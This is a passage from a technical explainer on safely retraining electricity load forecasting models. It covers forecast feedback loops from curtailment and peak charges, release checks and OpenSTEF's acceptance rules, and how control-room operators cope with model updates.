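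The training window determines how quickly the loop does harm. If software retrains the model monthly on the past month's average peak, the forecast alternates between 110 and 100 MW, and the line is safe for one month and overloaded by 10 MW every day of the next. With a one-year window, no release in the first year lowers the forecast by as much as 1 MW, but the overload reaches 5 MW by the ninth month.

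### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank's model predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A load forecast that triggers curtailment has the opposite effect, because curtailment makes the predicted load less likely to occur.

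Write *θ* for a model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of the data that arise while that model is in service. Perdomo and colleagues define two properties:

- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would have a lower average loss on *D*(*θ*). Retraining on the data it has produced returns the same model.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that *it* would produce in service.

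The loss is whatever measure of error the engineers choose. The stable model and the optimal model can differ, for instance when forecasting an event makes it more likely. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and one in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss.

On the overloaded line, a forecast of 105 MW is stable and optimal because it has zero error on the load that results from it. The loss measures only forecast error, so the overload doesn't affect either property. If the loss included the costs of overloads and curtailment, and a megawatt of overload cost more than a megawatt of curtailment, the best forecast would be 110 MW. Kok and colleagues point out that missing a real overload may cost far more than curtailing unnecessarily, because an overload can ruin equipment.

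*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes between predicting an outcome accurately and wanting to steer it, as when doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it. Congestion forecasts are also made to help prevent what they predict. They should predict what the load would be if nobody acted, but meters never record that load on days when someone does act.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount), the loss responds smoothly to changes in both the model and the data, and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The line is a borderline case because each extra megawatt in the forecast lowers the recorded load by a full megawatt, so a model trained only on the latest month alternates between two forecasts forever. If customers delivered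 only 80% of each requested cut, the same model would settle at a forecast of about 105.6 MW, leaving the line overloaded by 5.6 MW.

Convergence should reassure a grid operator only if the stable model is also useful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". For the line, this means that more data of the same kind will never reveal the problem, however often the software retrains.

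### Peak charges in Texas and Ontario

Customers can change their load in response to a forecast without any request from the grid operator. The Texas transmission charges that lead cryptocurrency miners to switch off in summer depend on four monthly peak intervals, and nobody knows for certain which interval counts until the month is over. Collins (2026), in *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response*, presents a consultants' review that gives the 2025 rate as $68.55 per kilowatt per year. Cutting 1 MW in all four intervals therefore saves about $68,550 a year, so customers have ample reason to follow the forecasts and switch off whenever a peak looks likely.

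On 24 high-load days in the summer of 2024, customers cut an average of 3,509 MW between 4 and 5 p.m., when these peaks are common. The largest cut was 4,949 MW. The figures cover all demand response, but the peak charges drive most of it. In the hour of highest net load, usually between 7 and 9 p.m., the average cut was only 1,331 MW.

On very hot afternoons, the charges reduce demand by about 3,500 MW, roughly 4% of ERCOT's summer peak. A model fitted to these records without an input for the charges includes that reduction in its forecasts. The forecasts may be accurate for years, as long as customers keep responding to the charges in the same way. But the Texas regulator is now reviewing the charges, and if it abolished them, much of that load could return on the hottest afternoons of the following summer.

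Butler notes that customers respond to the peak they expect. If a forecast wrongly makes an afternoon look mild, they may not cut back their use. Load then exceeds the forecast both because the forecast underestimated demand and because customers did not reduce it.

In *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat the peak as an outcome of customers' own decisions. They simulated 5,000 MW of flexible load on ERCOT's peak day of 2023, using two rules for how customers shift consumption. When customers responded to what the others had just done, the peak fell by 2.15% on average, but in the worst cases it rose by 1.08% because customers with little spare capacity all moved load into the same interval. When customers responded to the others' average past behaviour, the peak fell by 5.53%.

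Shared forecasts can cause the same kind of herding. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that grid operators publish a rolling average of the probability that each interval will be the peak, so that customers react less abruptly. Both the numbers in a published forecast and the way the operator presents them influence the load.

The simulation has the data problem it describes. Its baseline is the load ERCOT measured on the 2023 peak day, which already included some cuts in response to the charges. Zhang and colleagues assume these cuts were minor, but that assumption may not hold, since cuts a year later were almost 5,000 MW, as much as all the flexible load in the simulation.

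Ontario has a similar scheme, the Industrial Conservation Initiative. Participants pay a charge based on their share of demand in the province's five peak hours of the year, and the grid operator, IESO, publishes forecasts that help them spot those hours. IESO's *Industrial Conservation Initiative Update* (2022) puts the resulting reduction in demand in 2021 at 1,200 MW.

For long-term planning, the operator estimates demand without the scheme and subtracts the predicted response as a final adjustment, according to IESO's *2026 Annual Planning Outlook Demand Forecast Methodology* (2026). In IESO's *Demand Forecast Module*, the predicted response now flattens the demand curve on peak days. This is plausible because if everyone avoids 5 p.m., demand at 4 or 6 p.m. may become the new peak, so customers have to cut for longer to be safe.

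ERCOT uses its forecast to decide how many plants to start, so it needs to predict the load after customers have responded to peak charges. Alliander, in the Netherlands, needs to predict the load before anyone acts so that it can decide whether to curtail. A grid operator that makes both decisions needs two forecasts, and it can't train both on a single series of measured load.

### Putting the missing load back

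Any remedy requires a log of interventions, with the time and place of each one, the load reduction the grid operator requested, the reduction customers delivered, and the forecast that prompted the request. Peak charges make logging harder because customers don't have to tell anyone why they reduced their load.

With a log, engineers can add the curtailed power back to the measured load before training. On the overloaded line, a measured peak of 105 MW plus 5 MW of curtailment gives 110 MW. Even if they correct only new records, the forecast rises to 107.5 MW the next day and 110 MW the day after, and stays there although the meters now read 100 MW. Kok and colleagues want engineers to score forecasts against the load expected without intervention too, which would correct the unfair comparison between the incumbent and the candidate.

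Grid operators already make similar corrections for other reasons. In its long-term forecast, ERCOT (2024) adds the past output of rooftop solar panels back to the recorded load before fitting the model, and then subtracts a separate solar forecast.

The reconstructed load is only an estimate, and the requested reduction is a poor guide to the actual reduction. During Winter Storm Elliott, demand response delivered only about a quarter of the reduction PJM expected.

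Suppose customers on the overloaded line deliver 60% of each requested cut. If engineers add back what customers delivered, the forecast is correct at 110 MW, but a request for 10 MW yields only 6 MW and the line is overloaded by 4 MW. If they add back what the operator requested, the forecast climbs to 116.7 MW. The request is then 16.7 MW, customers deliver 10 MW, and the line carries exactly 100 MW. The second method keeps the line safe, but its forecast is 6.7 MW too high, and it curtails 6.7 MW too much on a day when customers deliver everything. It would be better to keep the correct forecast and estimate the delivery rate separately, so the operator knows to request 16.7 MW to get 10 MW.

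Another error arises because household electricity use rebounds after a requested cut, much as it does after a disconnection. The review that Collins presents found that homes used more electricity than their estimated baseline once a cut ended. If engineers add back the cut at 5 p.m. but don't remove the rebound at 8 p.m., the reconstructed evening load is too high.

Filling curtailed hours with the old model's forecast was a weak remedy after the Texas disconnections, and here it creates a worse loop. If the true peak on the line falls from 110 to 95 MW but the model still forecasts 110 MW, the operator curtails 10 MW and the meters record 85 MW. Adding the logged cut back to the meter reading gives the correct 95 MW. Filling in the forecast gives 110 MW again, so the retrained model keeps forecasting 110 MW and the operator keeps curtailing customers unnecessarily.

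A third approach is to directly forecast what the load or output would be without intervention, using inputs that the intervention does not affect. It works best for wind and solar parks, whose potential output depends mainly on the weather. *On Autoregressive Deep Learning Models for Day-Ahead Wind Power Forecasting* (Meisenbacher, Dado and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of model for turbines that grid operators sometimes shut down to relieve overloaded lines. Three neural networks used the past day's output along with weather forecasts. The other models used a power curve, which relates output to wind speed, and did not use past output. The power-curve models had lower errors and needed less data cleaning.

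Using past output as a model input is a problem even without retraining. If a turbine stood still yesterday because of a shutdown order, a model that uses yesterday's output may forecast another standstill tomorrow. The grid operator would then underestimate how much power the turbine could produce and how much it may need to curtail. A power-curve model avoids this, though engineers still have to remove the shutdowns from its training data so that it doesn't learn that strong wind sometimes produces no power.

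Consumption is harder to forecast this way, because nothing determines what a factory or a cryptocurrency mine will use the way wind speed determines a wind farm's output. Training only on days without curtailment would leave no training data for the overloaded line, and few days with high load for a line whose peaks vary.

Engineers can test a reconstruction method on days when nobody intervened. They hide the measured load for a few hours, estimate it as if the grid operator had curtailed demand, and compare the estimate with the measurement. This gives them an error range for the reconstructed load, although those days are mostly milder than days when the operator has to curtail.

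## Testing a retrained model before it goes live

The fourth premise of automatic retraining is that the acceptance score reflects operational harm. A score can favour the wrong model if the forecast has altered the records used to calculate it. Even with clean records, this can happen if the score measures something other than operational harm.

### A lower error and a worse forecast

In the invented region, 2% of hours are peaks, or about 175 hours a year. The incumbent's mean absolute error is 300 MW in those hours and 200 MW in the rest. Retraining produces a candidate with an error of 180 MW in ordinary hours and 700 MW at the peaks, where its forecasts are nearly always too low. The averages over all hours are

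- incumbent: 0.98 × 200 + 0.02 × 300 = 202 MW
- candidate: 0.98 × 180 + 0.02 × 700 = 190.4 MW.

The candidate scores almost 6% better, although its typical error at the peak is larger than the 600 MW reserve. The table is based on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve and have no bias, except that the candidate's peak forecasts are 700 MW too low on average, with a standard deviation of 250 MW.

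| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 202 MW | 190.4 MW |
| Root mean squared error | 254 MW | 247 MW |
| Ordinary hours a year in which demand exceeds forecast plus reserve | 72 | 34 |
| Peak hours a year in which demand exceeds forecast plus reserve | 10 | 115 |

The retrained model has a lower error than the live model even on root mean squared error, despite forecasting peak hours worse, because those hours are so rare. The problem does show up in the number of hours when the reserve is too small, which rises from 82 to 149. In a test month without peaks, however, even that count falls, from about six hours to three, and the mean absolute error falls from 200 to 180 MW.

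A grid operator can score peak hours separately and reject any candidate that does worse in them. This works only if the test data contain enough peak hours.

### Scoring forecasts by what they cost

Another approach is to score a forecast by the cost of the decisions it leads to. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary error scores can miss the unequal consequences of forecasting too much and too little. It adds that staff at California's grid operator may deliberately adjust load forecasts, for example to have more plants ready to raise their output quickly. Such an adjustment can help even if it makes the forecast less accurate.

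*The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) compares forecast accuracy with dispatch cost on a model of the German grid. A forecasting model trained for low dispatch cost reduced that cost by 2.82% compared with one trained for accuracy, although its accuracy score was 18.5% worse. In a single training run, a 12% better accuracy score changed the cost by less than 0.1%. Doubling the assumed price of a shortage reduced the gain from cost-based training from 3.31% to 2.76%. The experiment treated each period separately, so it left out the day-ahead decision about which plants to start.

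At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), Beichter, Werling and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Focused Retraining of Forecast Models for Optimization Problems in Smart Energy Systems*, applied the idea to retraining. They studied houses with solar panels and a battery. Software forecasts each house's net consumption, plans its exchange with the grid for the next day and pays a penalty for deviating from the plan. The method has four steps:

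1. Run the planning software with many different forecasts and record the resulting costs.
2. Train a neural network to predict the cost from the forecast, the actual consumption, the battery's charge and a few statistics about the building.
3. Train an ordinary forecasting model for each building.
4. Retrain that model to reduce a weighted sum of its forecast error and its predicted cost.

The weights give both parts equal influence. Without the forecast error, retraining could produce forecasts unlike any the cost network was trained on, and its cost estimates for them would be unreliable.

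The researchers tried several error measures in step 3. One of them, the pinball loss, adds *q* for each unit by which a forecast is too low and 1 − *q* for each unit it is too high. At *q* = 0.5 it is equivalent to the mean absolute error, and at *q* = 0.75 it penalizes low forecasts three times as much per unit as high ones. The table gives the average daily cost per building for four of the eight measures.

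| Error measure in step 3 | Before step 4 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball, *q* = 0.5 | €7.11 | €6.22 |
| Mean squared error | €5.53 | €5.07 |
| Pinball, *q* = 0.75 | €4.59 | €4.45 |
| Pinball, *q* = 0.9 | €11.14 | €8.82 |

Retraining for cost helped with all eight measures across 199 buildings. Beichter and colleagues report an improvement of at least 7.29%, but they measure it against the cost with a perfect forecast. The smallest improvement came at *q* = 0.75, where the average cost fell by 3%. Choosing *q* = 0.75 instead of 0.5 in step 3 lowered the average cost by 35%, so most of the benefit came from penalising low forecasts more heavily, which needs no cost network.

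Unlike a forecast for a household battery, a regional load forecast serves several decisions with different costs, and a model trained for one of them may be badly biased for another. Kok and colleagues warn that a model chosen only for how well it predicts overloads may predict load poorly in general, which makes it less trustworthy.

It is probably safer to keep training for accuracy and use cost in the release check. Engineers could rerun the plant-scheduling software for past days with both models' forecasts, then compare fuel costs and shortages. In *Automating Value-Oriented Forecast Model Selection by Meta-learning*, Werling, Beichter and colleagues also look for the model that best suits its application, again using household batteries.

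### Checking the data and the recent score

Every release check will reject some good candidates. In the earlier cost example, retraining saved $144,000 and a bad release cost $20 million. Wrongly rejecting 5% of good candidates would therefore cost about $7,200 per retraining, and the check would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a bad release by 0.04 percentage points. A grid operator can therefore justify fairly strict checks, as long as they stop some bad releases.

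Data validation comes first because contaminated training data can both degrade the candidate model and make its score unreliable. Validation catches obvious faults with little effort but usually misses plausible-looking ones, as in the earlier examples.

The next check compares the candidate with the incumbent on recent data that neither model has trained on. This catches broken software, badly chosen settings and a candidate that has memorised its training data. But a month of data is too little to detect small differences reliably. If the difference between the models' daily errors has a standard deviation of 60 MW and the days are independent, the average difference over 30 days has a standard error of 11 MW. A candidate that is 5 MW worse in the long run would still have the lower average error in about a third of such tests.

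If engineers hold back the latest month of data for testing, the retrained model misses the data that matters most after drift. They can refit the model with that month included after testing it, but then the model they release is not quite the one they tested.

### How few extreme days there are

To test in April how well a model forecasts peaks, a grid operator needs a fixed set of past stress periods, such as the worst heatwaves, cold spells and holiday storms on record. Both models forecast the load in these periods from the actual weather. The candidate in the example would fail immediately if the set included days like those it gets wrong.

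Smaller faults are harder to find. Suppose the set contains ten separate peak days and the errors have a standard deviation of 376 MW, like the incumbent's peak errors in the example. The standard error of the average is then 119 MW. A bias of 700 MW would be obvious, but an apparent bias of 150 MW, a quarter of the reserve, could easily be due to chance. Scoring every hour of those days adds little, because errors within one heatwave are correlated. The invented region would have even fewer severe cold events, about two in ten years.

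Winter storm days are useful for both testing and training. If the retrained model has trained on a storm, its score for that storm will overstate how well it forecasts new ones, but if engineers exclude the storm, the model has less cold-weather data to learn from. They can train a test copy without one storm, score it on that storm, and repeat this for each of the other storms before training the final model on all the data. This tests the training method rather than the exact model that goes live.

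Load records from old stress periods need the same corrections as old training data. They should include demand from data centres and heat pumps added since then, as well as any demand that the grid operator curtailed. Otherwise, a candidate model that forecasts today's load correctly would appear to forecast too much.

Simulation can supply extreme days missing from the historical data, along with a known correct answer, which real load never provides. Kok and colleagues recommend using it in addition to historical tests, but warn that a model may do much worse in practice because simulated data are usually a simplified version of real data. If engineers simulate a cold spell by extending the usual temperature curve, a retrained model built on the same assumption will pass.

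### Limits on how much the forecast may change

Some of the most useful checks don't require measured demand. Engineers can run the retrained model and the current one on the same invented inputs, such as every temperature from 0°F to 105°F at each hour of a working day, and compare the forecasts. If the retrained model forecasts 500 MW less than the current one at 100°F and 5 p.m., engineers should find out why before summer.

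Kok and colleagues suggest two related tests. In a sensitivity test, engineers vary one input and check whether the forecast responds sensibly. In a robustness test, they search for the small change in the inputs that alters the forecast most, because a model with good average accuracy can still produce a very bad forecast for rare inputs.

A limit on change can't show which model is right. A candidate that has correctly learned about a new 300 MW data centre would exceed a limit of 200 MW, so exceeding it should lead to a review rather than automatic rejection. If both models make the same error, comparing them won't reveal it. The limit also misses gradual errors, such as those caused by the faulty meters, which lowered the forecast by about 8 MW each month. Also comparing the candidate with a model from a year earlier would reveal most of that change.

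### Parallel running and staged release

In a parallel run, the candidate model forecasts from live data while the control room continues to use the incumbent. This can reveal problems that stored data often hide, such as a weather feed that arrives ten minutes late or an archived input that isn't available when the forecast is due. The run shows little about peaks unless some occur during it. It also doesn't show how the load would respond to the candidate's forecasts, so the better model would still look worse on the overloaded line in the earlier example.

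A staged release limits the influence of retrained models at first. A grid operator with thousands of local models, for example, can start by updating 100 sites. This catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If a fault affects ten of a region's 3,000 local models, a randomly chosen pilot group of 100 would include none of the ten about 71% of the time.

The regional forecast has no pilot sites, but engineers can blend the candidate model's forecast with the incumbent's. If the candidate's peak forecast is 700 MW too low and the incumbent is unbiased, a blend with 25% weight on the candidate would be 175 MW too low. The reserve can cover that error if nothing else goes wrong, but a smaller error is harder to notice.

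### Rollback and fallback

Rollback means putting the previous model back into service. It is quick if the grid operator has kept the model, its settings and the software it needs. However, someone has to notice the fault first, and rollback can't make up for a missed order to start a power plant that morning. The previous model may also be out of date, especially if the operator retrained because demand had really changed.

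When neither model can run, the system needs a fallback forecast. Last week's load is a common choice and is reasonable for an ordinary week. But in the invented region, where load rises by 100 MW per degree, it would be 1,000 MW too low on the first day of a heatwave 10 degrees hotter than the same day a week earlier. For the main regional forecast, an older version of the full model is therefore a better first fallback, as long as its inputs are still arriving.

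### OpenSTEF as a worked example

OpenSTEF, the program behind Alliander's congestion forecasts, automates much of this process. OpenSTEF's *Deployment* describes a typical set-up that trains models daily or weekly and makes new forecasts every 15 minutes. According to OpenSTEF's *Forecasting*, the program skips training by default if the stored model is no more than seven days old. Otherwise it trains a new model and can compare it with the stored one.

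The exact rule is in OpenSTEF's source code. The default score is R², the share of the variation in load that the forecast explains. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that always gives the average load scores 0. The program accepts the candidate if

candidate's R² ≥ incumbent's R² / 1.2.

The division is meant to favour newer models. OpenSTEF's draft guide *Reliability and Fallback Strategies* explains that a slightly better old model should not block a newer one "that will age better".

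This margin is wider than it looks. Suppose load in the invented region has a standard deviation of 1,250 MW and the incumbent's errors have a standard deviation of 250 MW. The incumbent's R² is then 1 − 250²/1,250², or 0.96, so a candidate can pass with only 0.80. At that score, the standard deviation of the candidate's errors is 559 MW, more than twice the incumbent's. If that candidate enters service and has the same R² at the next test, the next candidate can pass with only 0.67.

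The rule is strictest where load is hard to predict. At a site where the incumbent's R² is 0.60, the candidate needs 0.50, which allows its mean squared error to be only 25% higher. If the incumbent's score is negative, the division raises the threshold above that score, so a candidate must be clearly better to be accepted. Users can change both the score and the margin, and Alliander may well do so. But no margin on R² would stop the candidate with the bad peaks, because its R² is slightly higher than the incumbent's.

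The choice of test data is another weakness. The program calculates separate scores for training, validation and test data, according to OpenSTEF's *ModelFitResult*, but it decides whether to release the candidate by comparing scores on all the data together. The candidate's score therefore largely measures how well it fits data it was trained on. The incumbent has usually trained on much of the same data, so the comparison may not be very unfair, but it is weak evidence of how well either model will forecast next week.

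In some cases OpenSTEF makes no comparison and keeps the candidate:

- It can't load the incumbent.
- The incumbent can't produce a score, for example because the new data lack a column it needs.
- The model's descriptive tags have changed.
- One of the two scores is missing, in which case the program assumes an improvement.

Several of these cases can arise after someone has changed the inputs or settings, when a comparison would be most useful. If a candidate is rejected, no new model is stored, so a system that trains daily will try again the next day. Models trained on bad data therefore have several chances to pass.

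The data checks are basic by default. OpenSTEF's *Reliability and Fallback* explains that the program stops if load has been zero for 24 hours or if fewer than half of the load readings are present. The program catches a meter stuck at a nonzero value, such as 40 MW, only if the user turns on another setting. The guide warns against making the time limit too short, because some factories and solar parks have real flat periods.

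One fallback method predicts zero for every hour, on the assumption that the connection is inactive or its meter is broken. If the meter on a busy line has failed, this forecast misses any coming overload. Users can choose the historical median instead, which is safer but still misses peaks. Another fallback, described in OpenSTEF's *BaseCaseForecaster*, repeats last week's load and fills gaps with load from two weeks ago.

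Fallback code needs testing too. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of OpenSTEF* lists a fix to the fallback strategy in version 3.4.50 that the developers reversed in the next release.

### What version 4 changed

According to OpenSTEF's older documentation, a forecast is always available and every fallback forecast carries a label, so that staff can later trace which forecasts a decision relied on. Version 4, which LF Energy released in August 2026, leaves more of this work to the user. OpenSTEF detects bad data and supplies fallback models, but the user's own software must catch the error and choose the fallback. The fallback forecast has the same format as a normal one, so a grid operator that wants a label needs to add it in its own software. The draft guide recommends marking these forecasts so that control-room operators can recognize them.

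The OpenSTEF project describes version 4 as a complete redesign. This version split the program into separate packages and dropped the one that handled scheduling and databases. Users are responsible for those tasks and for any monitoring beyond simple logs. This suits a company with its own data engineers, but two companies that run OpenSTEF may now have very different safeguards.

Version 4 also made rollback easier. It stores each accepted model with its training data, and in a January pre-release OpenSTEF (2026) added an option to choose which stored model makes the forecast. However, the next candidate is still compared with the most recently stored model. After a rollback, that is the withdrawn model unless someone has deleted it, so a poor candidate may only have to match a model that has already failed.

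Salivio (2026), in *Lf Energy launches modular OpenSTEF 4.0 forecast suite*, lists three main additions: a way to combine several models, a pretrained model, and a testing package called BEAM. BEAM matters most for release checks. According to LF Energy's *OpenSTEF 4.0 Architecture Document*, it records the time each reading describes and the time the reading became available, so a test of last July's forecasts can't use a meter correction that arrived in August.

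The design also includes tests of retraining strategies. A grid operator could replay five years of monthly retraining and see how often a new model would have done harm. This would give 60 releases for one regional forecast, which is too few to measure a failure rate below 1%, but 180,000 for 3,000 local models. Many of the failures would happen in the same week for the same reason, but the larger replay would still be far better evidence than any single release check.

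### The 2026 validation framework

Kok and colleagues, who work at the Dutch metrology institute VSL, TU Delft and Alliander, argue that testing a machine-learning forecast once is not enough. Its inputs keep changing, and engineers may retrain it. Their draft framework therefore covers the whole process around the model, in ten parts:

1. quality of the input data
2. similarity between current inputs and training data
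3. preparation of the training data
4. explanations of what drives the forecasts
5. choice of target and score
6. past performance by type of site, season, weather and time of day
7. uncertainty
8. worst cases
9. simulated data
10. software development practice

The sixth part would expose the candidate that forecasts peaks badly if the historical data included enough peaks. The seventh covers how errors in the inputs affect the forecast. Engineers can generate many plausible versions of tomorrow's temperatures, run the model on each and measure the spread of the results. They have to correlate the errors in neighbouring hours, because a heatwave that arrives early makes the whole afternoon hotter than forecast. Staff should also list influences for which no data exist, such as desert dust or snow on solar panels.

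In a provisional example, Kok and colleagues compared two OpenSTEF models, one based on decision trees and one linear, at five types of grid site. The models had about the same mean absolute error, but the linear model was better at forecasting the range of possible loads. A release check based on the average error would not show this difference, even though grid operators need that range to judge the risk of an overload.

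The draft sets no pass marks and does not specify which parts to repeat after each retraining. Repeating all ten parts every week for thousands of models would be impractical without extensive automation. The researchers expect to publish full test reports by the end of the project in May 2028.

### When release can be automatic

No published source gives a complete rule for when to release a grid forecasting model automatically, so the table combines published practice with inferences from the examples and costs above.

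| Situation | Release | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A local model whose failure would cost little, with all checks passed | Automatic | OpenSTEF automates acceptance after a score comparison; the need for stress tests and change limits is inferred |
| The main regional forecast | A person approves | Inferred from the cost of a bad release |
| New inputs, new settings or no valid comparison with the incumbent | A person approves | Inferred; OpenSTEF keeps the candidate when it can't compare |
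| A forecast change beyond the set limit, or many local forecasts moving the same way at once | A person approves | Inferred; Kok and colleagues recommend sensitivity and worst-case tests but set no limit |
| Frozen meters or too few readings | Frozen | OpenSTEF stops the main model; freezing releases is inferred |
| Load switched between substations | Frozen until the training data match the new layout | Kok and colleagues require a fixed layout; the freeze is inferred |
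| Load shedding or curtailment in the new training data | Frozen until engineers correct the records | Kok and colleagues require the correction; the freeze is inferred |
| A severe storm or heatwave, under way or forecast | Frozen | Inferred |

The argument for freezing model releases during a storm is that a bad release would do the most damage then, when staff have the least time to investigate it. Staff would also have to get used to a new model's errors during an emergency.

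A freeze also has risks. In March 2020, keeping the old models unchanged would have left French load forecasts with errors of about 5% for weeks. An engineer should be able to approve an emergency change during a freeze, preferably a small correction that is easy to inspect and reverse. The freeze also needs an end date, after which someone has to renew it or let retraining resume. Otherwise the current model could stay in service for months because nobody has finished correcting the storm data.

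Engineers need a separate way to exclude the hours of load shedding from models that adapt continuously, because stopping releases does not stop these models from updating. A Kalman filter or an automatic bias correction, for example, adjusts to each new measurement without producing a new version.

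## Telling control-room operators that the model has changed

A retrained model can pass every release check and still reduce the accuracy of the forecast that the control room uses. Before acting on a model's forecast, operators often adjust it for the errors they have come to expect. The fifth premise of automatic retraining is that operators can cope when those errors change without notice.

### Corrections by hand

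The market monitoring department at California's grid operator, California ISO, publishes the size of these adjustments. According to its *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), ISO staff raised the load forecast for the hour from 6 to 7 p.m. in 2025 by an average of about 1,400 MW in the market that schedules plants in 15-minute steps, and by about 430 MW in the 5-minute market. The largest evening averages in 2023 and 2024 were about 400 MW higher than in 2025.

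Staff don't make these regular adjustments only to correct forecast errors. They also raise the forecast so that the software keeps more plants ready to increase their output. The adjustment is three times as large in the 15-minute market as in the 5-minute market, so this purpose probably accounts for much of the 15-minute adjustment. Staff make other adjustments in response to conditions on a particular day. On 14 and 15 March 2025, some exceeded 2,500 MW when plants deviated from their schedules and solar output was unusually low.

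California ISO reports that the adjustments also help make power more expensive in the 15-minute market than in the 5-minute market during the evening peak. It has been trying to reduce its manual interventions, but its adjustments in the 15-minute market are still unusually large for a western grid.

A better load model would remove the need for only part of the 1,400 MW. If the control room records only the total, nobody can tell how much to drop after the model is retrained. A useful log would record separately how much was added because the forecast seemed too low and how much was added for spare capacity.

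### How a good correction becomes an error

In the invented region, the current model's forecasts for hot evenings are 150 MW too low on average, and control-room operators have learned to add 150 MW. The software then removes the bias by retraining the model on data that include last summer's new air conditioners, but nobody tells the control room. The table assumes that forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 250 MW.

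| Hot evenings | Mean absolute error of the model alone | Bias of the forecast in use | Mean absolute error of the forecast in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, operators add 150 MW | 234 MW | None | 200 MW |
| New model, operators still add 150 MW | 200 MW | 150 MW too high | 234 MW |
| New model, no correction | 200 MW | None | 200 MW |

Retraining improves the model's score by 34 MW but makes the forecast in use worse by the same amount, so a release check that scores only the model does not detect the harm.

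The opposite habit is more dangerous. If the old model forecast 150 MW too much and operators kept subtracting 150 MW after the same retraining, the forecast they used would be 150 MW too low. The chance that demand exceeds the forecast by more than the 600 MW reserve would rise from 0.8% to 3.6% in the affected hours.

Automatic bias correction can add to the confusion if the software measures the forecast's error after the operators have adjusted it. The outdated 150 MW that they still add then registers as an error in the new model, and the software starts to subtract 150 MW. This corrects the forecast until the operators stop adding the 150 MW, after which the forecast is 150 MW too low. To prevent this, the software has to store the model's forecast and the manual adjustment separately.

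Operators would eventually notice the change themselves, but it could take more than one summer. A 150 MW bias exceeds twice the standard error of the average only after 12 hot evenings, or more if the errors are correlated, and the summer in the earlier example had nine days above 90 degrees.

The same calculation casts doubt on the original habit, because operators who have seen five hot evenings can't reliably tell a biased model from bad luck. If the software retrains the model every month, each version may also be replaced before anyone has learned its typical errors.

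### Experiments with people and updated models

Researchers outside the grid industry have studied this problem for several years. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. People learn when to rely on a system by using it repeatedly, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Hatherley adds that the newest version is not necessarily more accurate in a given case, so users can't simply defer to it.

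In the best-known experiment, reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers played a game in which they sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective. A program named Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing.

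Marvin was right 80% of the time, so players who accepted every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, they had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the game, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, Marvin then failed on only some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares. For others, it also began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

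Players did better after the first kind of update, but after the second kind they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the new pattern of failures. Each new error they missed cancelled the gain from four right answers. Relearning would probably take much longer on a grid, because the game gave immediate feedback on every decision, while a control-room operator may wait months for the next comparable evening.

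Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right.

Researchers trained models on 200 examples and then new ones on 5,000. In one test, which predicted deaths in hospital, a standard measure of predictive performance rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning the new model was wrong in 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Monthly retraining of a grid model changes the training data far less, so compatibility should usually be much higher.

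Like the average error, the compatibility score can hide a problem at the peaks. A forecast could be counted as right if demand does not exceed it by more than the reserve. The candidate in the previous section that had a lower average error but forecast peaks badly would then have a compatibility of more than 98% over the whole year, but at most 36% in peak hours.

To make retraining more compatible, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors to the quantity that training minimises. Their tests suggest that developers can often gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but that they lose more accuracy as they demand more compatibility. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) improved this trade-off by about 20% on average by tailoring the update to each user. A control room can't do the same, because everyone on shift needs to work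 from one forecast.

However, the compatibility score does not cover the outdated correction on hot evenings, because a model that has lost an old error and gained no new ones counts as perfectly compatible. That makes sense in the game, where a player who still distrusts Marvin on blue squares only misses a chance to earn 4 cents. But a control-room operator who still adds 150 MW makes a good forecast worse, so the grid operator has to tell its control room about improvements as well as new faults.

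### Can people tell whether an update helped?

In a more recent experiment, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025, *Assessing Policy Updates*) tested ways of showing people what an update had changed. They analysed data from 280 online participants, who each watched a program move around a game board, collecting balls and avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software proposed an updated program. Participants in three of the four groups could compare it with the old one and choose which to keep.

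One group saw both programs on the board they had just used for their corrections, another on the board where the programs' scores differed most, and a third on a random board. The researchers judged each choice by the programs' average scores on 18 boards. When the update had made the program worse, 72.7% of choices were correct in the group that saw the board with the largest difference, compared with 42.0% in the group that saw the familiar board.

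In a control room, the equivalent display would show the old and new forecasts for the conditions where they differ most, such as 98°F at 6 p.m. on a working day. The release check that runs both models on the same invented inputs already identifies these conditions. Rerunning yesterday's forecast with the new model would be easier, but much less informative if yesterday was mild.

The experiment is limited as evidence for grids because the participants were not experts and the game had a known scoring rule. It also doesn't show how well people would have judged updates from text alone, because the fourth group, which received only a text notice, had no choice between the programs. Asking users for their opinion may be a poor way to test notices, since participants found the familiar board and the most informative board about equally satisfying.

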